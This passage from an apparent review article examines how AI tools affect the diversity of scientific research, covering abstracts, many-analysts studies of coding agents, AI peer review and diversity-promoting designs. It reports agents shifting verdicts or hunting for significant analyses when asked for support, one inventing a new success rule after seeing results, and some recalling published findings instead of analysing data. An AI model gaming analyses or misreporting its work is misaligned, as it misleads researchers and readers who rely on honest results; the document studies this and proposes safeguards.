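To see whether patterns like those in the survey also appear in published research, Bao and colleagues examined the abstracts of nearly 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74% of the medical abstracts and 77% of the social science ones contained no null statement, a sentence that reports or predicts the absence of an effect. The share without null statements had been falling, possibly because of reforms that encourage researchers to report failed predictions, but it rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially in medicine.

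A lack of null hypotheses can explain very little of this. About a quarter of abstracts contain a null statement, but authors hypothesise a null in only about 1% of papers, so most of these statements must describe results. Even if every null hypothesis disappeared, the share of abstracts without a null statement would rise by only about one percentage point. Any larger rise would have to come from the results that scientists get or choose to mention. Bao and colleagues suggest that AI could contribute by steering researchers towards questions with a lot of data, where even tiny effects become statistically significant.

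They also tested whether AI editing removes null statements by having Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model, polish 100,000 arXiv abstracts from 2019. The statements appeared just as often afterward. Polishing is therefore an unlikely cause, but arXiv contains little medicine, and asking a chatbot to write an abstract from scratch might give a different result.

The average medical paper also moved closer to the centre of its field after 2022, following a brief expansion, and the centre itself shifted faster. But the study doesn't identify which authors used a language model. Medical research was also moving on from the pandemic in those years, which could have changed both its topics and its results. The trend is worth investigating further, but it can't show that AI was responsible.

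### A simulation of hidden results

Bao and colleagues built a simulation to illustrate what could happen if AI produced more studies but made their errors more alike. In it, a field estimates many effects, most of them small. The average squared error for each one is:

error = bias² + *r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of studies, and *r* is the share of random error that all the studies have in common. Adding studies reduces only the last part. Hiding null results adds to the bias. Suppose a drug does nothing, and four studies estimate its effect as −2, −1, 1 and 2. The average is 0, which is correct. If only the last two are published, the average is 1.5.

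The team assumed three studies of each question in a field without AI and 30 in a fully automated one. It set *r* at 0.01 without AI and 0.20 with full automation, and gave the automated field a small extra bias. "Net knowledge" is 1 minus the average error. Bao and colleagues report the two figures for full automation, and the other two follow from their formula and settings.

| Field | No nulls hidden | Nulls hidden |
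|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.56 (75% hidden) |
| Full automation | 0.76 | 0.56 (85% hidden) |

In the simulation, the automated field accumulates more knowledge than a field with no AI when every result is visible, despite its shared errors, but the two do about equally well when null results are hidden. A field that mixes human and AI research does best.

The team chose all these numbers to illustrate the argument rather than measuring them. That includes the assumption that AI hides more null results than people do. The simulation shows that extra studies can't correct an error that all the studies share. It isn't a guide to how much AI real scientists should use, because different assumptions would change the best mixture.

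### What scientists' own caution adds

A model's hypothesis affects science only if somebody decides to test it, so Bao and colleagues looked at which hypotheses the scientists wanted to pursue. They compared each scientist's answers only with that scientist's other answers, so that generous or harsh raters didn't distort the result. Each extra point for probability went with 0.31 more points of willingness to pursue a hypothesis, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

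Suppose two hypotheses are equally feasible, but one scores 7 for probability and 4 for novelty, and the other scores 5 and 7. The first gains 2 × 0.31 = 0.62 from its higher probability, while the second gains 3 × 0.12 = 0.36 from its greater novelty, so the scientist would tend to choose the first, safer hypothesis.

Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. When ratings were equal, willingness to pursue a hypothesis was 0.13 points higher for each increase of 0.1 in cosine similarity, about the same difference as for an extra point for novelty. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue AI hypotheses, although both groups rated them much the same. Most of this difference came from social science, where the most cited scientists were about half a point less willing than the least cited. In the other fields the gap was around a tenth of a point or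 less.

All the scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so the reluctance of senior social scientists may be a reaction to AI itself, and the survey can't separate this from their view of the ideas. The scientists also didn't rate colleagues' hypotheses, so the survey can't show whether they are more cautious with AI's suggestions than with other people's. Rzhetsky and his colleagues found that biomedical researchers were already conservative before these tools existed. Saying in a 15-minute survey that you would study something is also much easier than spending a year on it.

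Bao and colleagues suggest that this caution could explain how research might narrow even when AI's suggestions are varied. For example, ten scientists might get the same list of ten hypotheses about a puzzle. If caution leads them all to choose the most probable one, and they agree on which that is, the field tests only that hypothesis. The field may test all ten if each scientist instead chooses the one closest to their own past work.

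The survey suggests that the first tendency is stronger. Two extra points for probability matter as much as a difference of nearly 0.5 in similarity, which would be a very large gap between two answers to the same question. But scientists also rated hypotheses as more probable when they resembled their own, so they may not agree on which hypothesis is the safe choice. Bao and colleagues could test this by showing the same hypotheses to several scientists in a field and counting how many different ones they choose.

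## Do AI agents all analyse data the same way?

After choosing a hypothesis, scientists must decide how to test it, and many now leave part of that work to a coding agent, a language model that can open data files, write and run code, look at the results and revise its analysis. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, regularly used such agents. One bad assumption could spread through a whole field if every agent analysed data the same way, but if their analyses all differed, a researcher could run several and report the answer they liked best.

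### Seventy-three teams with the same data

In a many-analysts study, independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data, so any differences in their results come from their analyses. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The data came from a long-running international survey that asks whether the government should provide things like jobs, health care and housing. Teams could measure immigration as the share of a country's population born abroad (the stock) or as the change in that share (the flow). Each team first reproduced an earlier study that had found no general effect, then submitted a plan for its own test before running it. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed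 a striking result to get published.

The 71 teams with numerical results produced 1,253 estimates, which ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A little over half were not statistically distinguishable from zero, about a quarter were negative and 17% were positive. Teams gave 89 verdicts in total, as some judged stock and flow separately. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12. Breznau and his colleagues catalogued 107 common decisions, such as which countries to include, but these and the researchers' characteristics explained only 5% of the variation in the estimates.

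In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, since support for pensions differs from support for housing. Much of the variation was also within teams, and most estimates were close to zero, as in the earlier study. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they had wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. The spread therefore overstates how much experts disagree about any single quantity, but it is still a fair benchmark for agents given the same loose task.

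### Twenty runs each of two agents

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave this task to Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent did everything from the plan to the written conclusion 20 times, with no human help and no memory of earlier runs. The table compares these runs with 20 of the human teams, chosen at random. The last three columns give the share of estimates that were clearly negative, unclear or clearly positive, with each team or run counting equally.

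| Group | Total estimates | Average per team or run | Negative | Unclear | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 342 | 15.9 | 22.1% | 58.5% | 19.4% |
| Claude Code | 1,058 | 52.9 | 19.3% | 76.8% | 3.8% |
| Codex | 359 | 17.9 | 23.4% | 60.8% | 15.8% |

Claude Code produced about three times as many estimates per run as Codex or the human teams. This is weak evidence of collective diversity, though, because 20 laboratories that each ran Claude Code once might all get the same 50 analyses.

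The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. On jobs, unemployment and income differences, neither agent's distribution of estimates differed significantly from the human teams'. Codex's differed on old-age support, and Claude Code's estimates were bunched more tightly than the human teams' on housing and health. Both agents differed from people on the scale that combines the survey questions into one score. Alizadeh and colleagues think the agents tended to build this scale from much the same questions each time, while human teams combined different ones for theoretical reasons.

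The agreement is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. The agents knew from their instructions that an earlier study had found no general effect, and their task was to test whether this result was robust. The human teams also knew of the result, having reproduced it, but the agents may also have known the findings that Breznau and his colleagues published in 2022. The models could have learned about those findings in training, and the agents could search the web during the task, although they were instructed not to consult published results. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), a similar study, reports that some agents in pilot runs recalled published findings instead of analysing the data.

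### Measuring whether two analyses use the same methods

Two analyses can reach the same estimate by different routes, so Alizadeh and colleagues also compared the routes. They described each statistical model as a list of yes-or-no decisions, 174 in all, and compared the lists using Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = decisions that both models made / decisions that at least one of them made

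Suppose one model includes Australia, uses the 2006 survey, adjusts for national income and fits a straight line. Another is the same except that it fits an S-shaped curve. The two models share three of the five different decisions that appear in at least one of them, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Decisions that appear in neither model, such as including Chile, don't count. Otherwise, any two models would look similar just because of what they both left out.

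| Pair of models | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Two human models | About 0.45 |
| Two Claude Code models | About 0.45 |
| Two Codex models | 0.70 |
| Claude Code and Codex | 0.55 |
| Human and Codex | 0.45 |
| Human and Claude Code | 0.38 |

No agent model was identical to a human one, and the closest match had a similarity of about 0.74. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matches the methodological diversity of human teams and Claude Code exceeds it. Codex did match the human teams in the number of models, but not in their content, since two Codex models typically had far more in common than two human ones. Most pairs of Codex models came from different runs, so methods would probably become more alike in a field that relied on Codex. Claude Code's models were about as varied as people's.

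The agents also shared some habits that few people had. Every model from both agents adjusted for national income per person, while only about 8% of the human models did. If immigration changes attitudes partly by changing a country's income, this adjustment hides part of the effect in every analysis the agents ran. The agents also always left out six Eastern European countries that some human teams used, but this may be because they were prompted to focus on advanced welfare states.

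The software used for these comparisons searched the agents' code for patterns and made mistakes. It found no Claude Code models that included both stock and flow, although Alizadeh and colleagues describe such a model as the agent's usual main analysis. The similarity scores are therefore approximate, but a few missed decisions are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.70 versus 0.45.

Some of the variety comes from choices that few analysts would notice making. In a second experiment, the agents tried to reproduce 72 published results from the earlier immigration study. Given the original code, they matched every result except one that was misprinted in the paper. Given only a description of the methods, Claude Code got the direction and significance right about 69% of the time and Codex about 78%, but they almost never got the exact numbers. One reason was that the 1996 survey recorded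 missing household incomes as 999,996, and the paper didn't explain how these values were handled. An analyst who didn't notice this would count people who hadn't answered among the richest in the sample.

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), a test of six models, found that some models left out data files or read years differently, and that repeated runs of the same task could lead to different conclusions. Kitcher's chemists benefit from using two methods, but differences that arise because one analysis left out a file add nothing to science.

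The 20 runs also had identical instructions, whereas real scientists would write their own. Their prompts might make the analyses more varied, or less varied if they all ask for the standard method. Because the experiment fixed the question and the data, it can't show whether agents would lead scientists to study the same questions. It is good evidence that agents don't always choose the same method, but it covers only two systems and one problem in social science.

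### The same estimates with a different verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues separate two stages of an analysis. The analyst first chooses the methods and calculates the estimates, then decides what the estimates imply about the hypothesis. Variety is useful in the first stage because it shows whether a result depends on one particular method, but in the second stage it lets people choose the conclusion they want.

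For example, an agent might estimate the effect of immigration on six kinds of social policy and find that five of the estimates are negative but only two are statistically significant. Under a rule that requires at least four significant negative estimates, the hypothesis fails. Without a rule, the agent can write that five of the six estimates are negative, as expected, and call the hypothesis supported. People have the same freedom. Among the human teams, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in verdicts.

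Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the 20 runs with two other prompts to see which stage is easier to influence. In one, they told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favoured tougher immigration laws. In the other, they told it to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

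| Prompt | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| States a belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Asks for support | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief hardly changed the average estimates, and the small rise in supportive verdicts could easily be chance. The agents did change their methods somewhat. Claude Code included more countries, for instance, while Codex more often adjusted for fixed differences between countries and years. But none of these changes was statistically significant on its own, and the two agents' changes were almost uncorrelated. With nearly 200 decisions and only 20 runs, some large differences would appear even if the belief had no effect.

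Alizadeh and colleagues contrast this with people, whose beliefs do seem to affect their estimates. They rely on *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), which re-examined the 71 human teams and found that those in favour of immigration chose methods that produced more positive estimates. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute this finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They say that a coding error excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the pattern, and that the effect is no longer significant once they are included. Borjas and Breznau reject the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026). Until this is settled, it is unclear whether agents are less influenced by such beliefs than people are.

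The request for support had a much clearer effect. Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 10% to 90%, while the share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26%, a change within the margin of error. Anyone who checked only those estimates would have seen almost no effect from the prompt. Codex barely changed its verdicts.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to plans that lacked a rule for what would count as support. Claude Code included such a rule in 11 of its 20 plans under the standard prompt, but in only eight when the prompt asked for support. Of the 20 runs with that second prompt, 18 supported the hypothesis, including at least ten of the 12 without a rule and at least six of the eight with one. Writing a rule into the plan was therefore not enough to protect the verdict. In one of the runs that had a rule, Claude Code introduced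 a new one after seeing the results, counting how many estimates pointed in the right direction.

### Agents can also search for a better result

In other studies, instructions have changed the statistical results as well as the verdicts. Bertran and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four older models on three datasets, including one about whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Their prompts ranged from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that openly encouraged the agent to hunt for a supportive analysis. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the second prompt than with the first, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made much less difference, which matches Alizadeh and colleagues' findings.

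But for two of the three datasets, the agents looking for support also reported smaller p-values. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect, so these agents found analyses that made the evidence look stronger. An AI auditor read the record of every run and rejected about a third, including more than half of those with the strongest instruction to find support. This reduced the gap between prompts but didn't close it, because many of the one-sided analyses were defensible individually.

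Newer agents will do this even when they aren't directly asked to favour one side. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four of them simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, although an analysis fixed in advance would produce one only 5% of the time. An analyst who ran 15 independent tests on such data and reported the strongest result would get a significant one about 54% of the time.

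The team also tested agents on the immigration data. GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. The choice of analysis therefore needs protection as well as the verdict, even though the verdict was more vulnerable for Claude Code.

### When AI edits the conclusion or reviews the paper

A scientist who analyses data without AI may still use a chatbot to help write up the results. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) argue that this can change what the author concludes. Their evidence for this comes from essays by members of the public and students, not from scientific papers.

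In an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a chatbot. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were neutral about 69% more often than those by people who had no chatbot. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write the essay.

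The second test avoids this problem. The team took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, and asked three language models to revise them using an expert's comments. The students had revised the same essays themselves, mostly with small changes in different directions. The models made larger changes, which tended to move all the essays in the same direction. Even when the team asked only for grammar corrections, a model sometimes changed the argument. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. The corrected version dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce them efficiently.

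Scientific writing may be less vulnerable, because an abstract has to match the results in the paper. In Bao and colleagues' test, AI polishing didn't remove statements that an effect was absent, but the test wouldn't detect the loss of words like "perhaps", which cautious conclusions often depend on.

The evidence on peer review does come from scientists. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, where a detector classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. To compare reviews of the same papers, they chose about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one by AI. The AI reviews' scores averaged one point higher. These reviews focused less on whether a paper was clear and important, and more on whether others could reproduce the work and apply it at a larger scale.

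Part of the difference in scores may come from the reviewers, since those who hand the job to a chatbot may also be more lenient. Another language model sorted the comments into categories and may have made mistakes. Even so, chatbot reviews could seriously reduce the variety of research. Human reviewers disagree about what makes a paper good, which gives an unusual paper a chance of finding a sympathetic reader. If many reviews apply the same model's criteria, authors have a reason to write for those criteria.

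### Fixing the rule before the analysis

Alizadeh and colleagues' results suggest letting agents use varied methods but deciding in advance how to turn their estimates into a verdict. For example, a team could have two different agents analyse the data ten times each, and claim support for its hypothesis only if at least 15 of the 20 analyses found a significant effect in the predicted direction. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* also recommends using agents from different companies, which would help but wouldn't remove habits the agents share, such as always adjusting for national income.

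The people running the study should write the rule themselves, since Claude Code usually found support even when its plan contained one. A short program could then apply the rule, so that no agent can reinterpret it. The rule also has to cover every analysis, because a strict threshold does little if the team can quietly drop five runs after seeing the results. Some runs will contain real errors, so the team should decide beforehand what counts as an error and have someone check for it without seeing the result. Bertran and colleagues also recommend that scientists publish their exact prompts, as they do their data and code, so that readers can see any instruction to look for support.

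A scientist who wants a single analysis could specify every detail in the prompt. The agent then couldn't choose a flattering method, but the scientist would also lose much of the reason for using an agent. Gunsilius and colleagues propose letting the agent choose freely and correcting the p-value afterwards. They rerun the agent on many random portions of the data and count how often it picks the same analysis. Suppose it does so in 30% of all reruns, but in 60% of those where that analysis gives a result at least as favourable as the original. The agent is then twice as likely to choose the analysis when the result is that favourable than it is overall, so a reported p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.04.

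In simulations, this lowered the rate of false findings to nearly 5%. It works only if the agent behaves consistently and accurately reports what it did. The reruns also correct only for the agent's choices, not for a scientist's decision to try a new prompt after disliking the first result.

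## Designing AI tools that keep researchers' ideas apart

A scientist can ask a chatbot what to study, or can bring an idea and ask for help with it. The first habit is the greater threat to collective diversity, because scientists who send the same request may get the same answer, while the ideas that scientists bring with them already differ. Liao and colleagues found that 68% of the 1,819 scientists whose ChatGPT messages they studied had used it to develop research ideas. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, explains that this counts only people who sent at least three such messages, and breaks the messages down:

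| What the scientist wanted | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Refine an idea the scientist already had | 36% |
| Help with a specific question the scientist supplied | 35% |
| Propose a question | 23% |
| Unclear | 6% |

Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring directions often asked the AI what to investigate, while those working on a specific question usually supplied it themselves. AI therefore has the most influence over a project's topic at the start, when the choice is still open.

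These percentages are rough, because software sorted the messages and nobody read them to check. They also don't show what the scientists did next. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, 许 (2026) reports that Liao considers it an open question how many of the AI's ideas end up in papers. In the same article, the research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik worries that scientists who get their ideas from AI will converge on the same popular topics.

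Scientists may not notice if an AI tool steers them all toward the same ideas, since variety isn't what most of them want from it. According to 智东西, when scientists explained why they expected AI to speed up discovery, 23% of their reasons concerned finding more promising questions and 14% concerned exploring a wider range. A tool that gave everyone the same promising question would still meet the first expectation. Keeping ideas apart benefits the research community as a whole, so someone has to design for it deliberately.

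### Rewarding variety during training

Developers usually finish training a language model by rewarding the answers that people prefer. If people like one kind of answer slightly more than the others, the model can get the highest reward by giving that kind nearly every time.

DARLING, short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning, changes the reward. As *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains, the model writes several answers to the same request, and a second model decides which of them make the same point in different words. Each answer then earns its quality score multiplied by a score for how much it differs from the rest. Here is an invented example, in which the model has answered the question "Why do teenagers sleep badly?" four times:

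| Answer | Quality | Share of the other answers that differ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light from phone screens | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.30 |
| Phone screens, reworded | 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.27 |
| Phone screens, reworded again | 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.27 |
| Early school hours | 0.7 | 3/3 | 0.70 |

A reward for quality alone would favour the first answer, but multiplying the scores gives the fourth more than twice the reward of the first. It also keeps the reward for nonsense low, because an answer with a quality of 0.1 can earn at most 0.1, however unusual it is.

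On five benchmarks of creative writing and instruction following, models trained for both variety and quality gave better and more novel answers than models trained for quality alone. In competition mathematics, they were right more often, both on the first attempt and when given several. This is probably because a model that tries more approaches during training finds better ones.

DARLING compares separate answers to the same request, much like the answers many scientists would get if they each asked a chatbot the same question. It should therefore increase the diversity of ideas across scientists, not just lengthen one user's list. But it was tested on stories and contest problems, which are very different from research hypotheses, and the result depends on how the system scores quality. For instance, if it used the reward model that Bao and colleagues trained on scientists' ratings, it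 would only vary answers among ideas that suit scientists' current taste.

### Changing the prompt

Retraining a model is expensive, and most scientists can change only their prompts. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) proposes asking for several answers together with the probability of each. The idea is that a chatbot gives its most typical answer when asked for one, but describes the wider range it learned in training when asked for a set with probabilities. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, without making the models less accurate on factual questions.

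Whether this helps a research community depends on what users do with the list. Suppose a chatbot that has five ideas about a disease gives one of them 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The chance that two laboratories get the same idea is the sum of the squared probabilities:

0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40

If both laboratories instead see all five ideas and each picks one at random, the chance that they pick the same idea falls to 5 × 0.2², or 0.20. But if both choose the idea that the chatbot marks as most probable, they are certain to match despite having a longer list. This is a realistic danger, because the scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey leaned towards the hypotheses they thought most likely to be true.

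Another option is to use prompts that steer each request towards a different area of knowledge. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that identifies two obstacles to variety in AI's ideas. The first is fixation, where early ideas limit the ones that follow. The second is that every session with the same chatbot draws on the same knowledge, whereas different people know different things. To counter the second, one laboratory might ask for ideas about muscle loss that start from research on hibernating bears, while another asks for ideas that start from spaceflight.

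This makes the ideas somewhat less relevant, since a badly chosen starting point leads to ideas that don't fit the problem. It also works only if laboratories use different starting points. A popular prompt that tells everyone to begin with hibernating bears would lead them all to similar new ideas, just as laboratories that set the same β in Sourati and Evans's algorithm would all get the same overlooked materials.

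### Using different models

If one chatbot tends to repeat itself, a community could use several. The coding agents that Alizadeh and colleagues tested show that the gain depends on which ones. Two analyses by Codex typically had a similarity of 0.70, two by Claude Code about 0.45, and one by each 0.55. If half of a field used each agent, half of all random pairs of analyses would combine the two agents and a quarter would come from each agent alone. The average similarity would be roughly:

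0.25 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.56

The mixture is more varied than Codex alone but less varied than Claude Code alone, though this comparison is approximate because it treats the typical values as averages. Adding a second model therefore doesn't guarantee more variety, particularly if companies train their models on much the same text.

*Epistemic Diversity Across Language Models Mitigates Knowledge Collapse* (2025) tested a mixture of models with deeper differences, created by dividing the training text among them. The researchers then retrained the models on their collective output ten times to simulate AI learning from AI-written text. Using more models slowed the decline, but only up to a point. With too few models, rare knowledge disappeared quickly, and with too many, each had too little text to learn from and performed poorly from the start. A field building its own set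 of specialised models would face the same trade-off.

An easier way to vary the text is to let a model look up documents. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025) counted the different claims that 27 models made about 155 topics. Nearly all the models produced less variety than a basic web search, and larger models produced less than smaller ones. Giving the models documents to draw on increased the variety, although by different amounts for different countries. The study measured claims about existing knowledge, not new hypotheses, but laboratories that gave the same chatbot different collections of papers would probably still get more varied suggestions than laboratories that all relied on what it learned in training.

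AI agents can also converge if they talk to one another. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that groups of agents sometimes settle on an idea too early because of the way they interact. Zollman's medical researchers similarly gave up on the better treatment after hearing all of each other's results. Letting agents develop their ideas separately before comparing them might help prevent this.

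A research community could also use AI tools that reason in different ways. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a system that the computer scientist Ross King helped build to study yeast genes. Adam stored biological knowledge and competing hypotheses as logical statements. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, carried them out with laboratory robots, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Unlike a language model, it had no tendency to repeat what authors often write, because it derived its hypotheses through logic. However, someone has to put the knowledge into logical form, which is practical only for a narrow subject. King wants future systems to combine logic, simulation and neural networks, mainly because that would make them more capable. It could also make their suggestions less alike, but only if different laboratories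 combined these methods differently.

### Giving each researcher a different direction

None of the designs so far coordinates what it suggests to different people. Xu and colleagues built DivAlign, a system that tracks what it has suggested to others.

In a small initial trial, Anthropic's Claude Haiku received the biographies and paper titles of 24 AI researchers and suggested one research direction for each. In two pairs of researchers, both members got nearly the same direction. All four worked on medical AI, and their directions all concerned how to measure the uncertainty of models that read medical images, a heavily cited subject.

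The obvious remedy would be to give one person in each pair somebody else's idea, but people can't simply trade. When a language model scored how well the directions suited the researchers, the average was 0.765 for the intended person and 0.594 for the others. The others were less able to carry out the work and to judge the relevant literature. DivAlign therefore has to find ideas that suit each person and still differ from everyone else's. It does this in four stages:

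1. A language model reads a researcher's biography and up to 15 papers, and summarises how their work has developed, what datasets or software they have built, and which problems they have left open.
2. The model proposes five directions for that researcher.
3. It scores each direction from 0 to 1 on whether the researcher could carry it out, whether they could engage critically with the literature, and how much they would grow. The growth score is highest when the researcher already has about 50% to 70% of the necessary skills. The average of the three scores is the direction's fit.
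4. The system chooses one direction for each researcher, subtracting points for similarity to those it has already chosen for others.

The score in the last stage is:

fit − λ × (similarity to the closest direction already chosen)

Similarity is the cosine similarity between embeddings, and λ sets how much it matters. Xu and colleagues used λ = 0.2. At each step, the system picks the highest-scoring pair of researcher and direction among the researchers who don't have a direction yet.

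Suppose that Ana and Ben both work on medical images, and each has two candidate directions:

| Researcher | Direction | Fit | Similarity to Ana's first direction | Score after Ana's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Uncertainty in CT scans | 0.80 | – | – |
| Ana | Scans from cheap portable machines | 0.74 | – | – |
| Ben | Uncertainty in X-rays | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Ben | Detecting faulty scanners | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

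The system first gives Ana her best direction, since nothing has been chosen yet and 0.80 is the highest fit. Ben's best direction then loses 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17 points for its similarity to Ana's, while his second loses only 0.08, so he gets the second. This lowers his fit by 0.02 and the similarity between the two researchers' directions from 0.85 to 0.40. With these similarities, the system would have given him the second direction even if doing so had lowered his fit by up to 0.09.

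Xu and colleagues then tested DivAlign on 95 AI researchers in five subfields, using 930 of their papers from 2018 to 2022. The table shows the average similarity between each researcher's direction and the closest direction given to anyone else.

| How the system chose | Similarity to closest direction | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Brief profile, one suggestion | 0.704 | 0.752 |
| Detailed profile, one suggestion | 0.706 | 0.772 |
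| Detailed profile, best fit of five | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| Detailed profile, five suggestions, with the penalty | 0.608 | 0.773 |

In the second row, a more detailed profile improved the fit but did nothing to keep people's ideas apart, which suggests that personalised AI will not solve the problem by itself. More than half of the improvement from the second row to the last came from the penalty. The average similarity between all pairs of directions fell less, from 0.331 with brief profiles to 0.294 with DivAlign, because most pairs were never close.

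A stronger model didn't help either. When Claude Sonnet wrote the directions instead of Haiku and each researcher got the best-fitting one, the similarity to the closest direction rose from 0.663 to 0.689. With the penalty, the two models' scores were closer, at 0.620 and 0.608. Better models may therefore increase the need for coordination, if they more often rate the same ideas as good.

### What it costs to keep people apart

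On these figures, the penalty did almost no harm, since DivAlign kept 99.9% of the fit. However, language models both wrote and judged the directions. When Sonnet scored the same candidates as Haiku, they agreed on the best one for only 29 of the 95 researchers. With five candidates each, choosing at random would have produced agreement for about 19. The fit score can separate a suitable direction from one meant for an unrelated researcher, as the first trial showed, but it seems to be a poor guide to which of several suitable ones is best, so a real loss of quality could easily go unnoticed.

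Fit may drop slightly when the system has more candidates to choose from. Going from one candidate to nine lowered similarity to the closest direction from 0.699 to 0.586, while fit fell from 0.769 to 0.753. (These scores come from a separate round of judging, so they don't match the table exactly.) When Xu and colleagues ignored fit and chose only for variety, fit clearly dropped.

Sixteen AI researchers also compared sets of five directions in subfields they knew, without knowing which system had produced each set. In 64 comparisons, they preferred DivAlign's sets more often for breadth, lack of overlap and quality. But the rival sets came from the brief profiles, so the judges' preference may be due as much to the detailed profiles and extra candidates as to the penalty. The judges also didn't rate how well each direction suited its intended researcher. Only the 95 researchers could do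 that reliably, and nobody asked them or checked whether they would pursue the ideas.

The test has no human baseline, and ninety-five people in five subfields will have some similar plans even without AI. Since the profiles stop in 2022, Xu and colleagues could compare DivAlign's directions with what the same researchers published afterwards. If those papers were more varied, even the best AI system in the test would be narrowing the field.

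DivAlign is nevertheless the most direct attempt among these designs to raise collective diversity, because it measures and penalises overlap between people. It needs only three calls to a language model per researcher. The harder problem is getting researchers to use the same system. DivAlign can't steer Ben away from an idea that Ana got from another company's chatbot, and competing laboratories may refuse to share their plans. A funder or a scientific society might be able to run such a service for its own members. It would need to adjust λ to the field, because in Kitcher's model a small community may do better by concentrating on one method.

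### Letting scientists put the hypothesis together

Another way to keep ideas apart is to have the AI supply parts and leave the scientist to assemble them. Jeon, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *HALO* with chemists who design drugs. These chemists usually start with a promising molecule, keep its core and change the fragments attached to it. But a change that improves one property may harm another. For example, a fragment that makes a drug dissolve better may also make it more toxic to the liver.

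Five medicinal chemists showed the HALO team how they already used AI to design molecules. They had a model generate improved molecules, grouped these by which property had improved, looked for fragments that recurred in each group, and combined fragments from different groups. HALO supports each of these steps. It generates molecules and groups them by which properties got better or worse. For each group, a language model explains the pattern and suggests ways to fix the properties that got worse. It can then suggest how to combine strategies from different groups, and the chemist edits and recombines them until the molecule meets the targets.

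If there were four groups with two strategies each, a chemist could combine strategies from two or more groups in 72 ways, using at most one from each group. Two chemists who see the same strategies can therefore easily end up with different molecules, but they may not if both accept the first combination the AI proposes.

Ten medicinal chemists compared HALO with a version that used the same AI model but didn't guide them through the steps. They rated HALO significantly higher for noticing patterns, finding strategies and combining them, and favoured it for the quality and diversity of the molecules. Many had a moment of sudden insight, after which they relied on the AI much less and edited the molecules by hand. Jeon and colleagues conclude that AI should offer a wide range of prompts before such a moment and intervene less afterwards.

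That pattern is encouraging for collective diversity because the final decisions came from people with different experience. But ten chemists are too few to show how varied a whole field's molecules would be, and the ratings don't show whether any of the molecules would work as drugs. The approach also takes more of a scientist's time than accepting a finished hypothesis, so it may appeal less to the many scientists who use AI mainly to finish tasks faster.

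### Searching for surprises

Some systems go further and explore data without waiting for a scientist's question. The system then needs its own way to decide what is worth pursuing. AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI, looks for Bayesian surprise, the amount by which a result changes a belief. It proposes a hypothesis about a dataset, asks a language model how likely the hypothesis is to be true, writes and runs code to test it, and asks again in light of the result. For a hypothesis that is either true or false, the surprise is:

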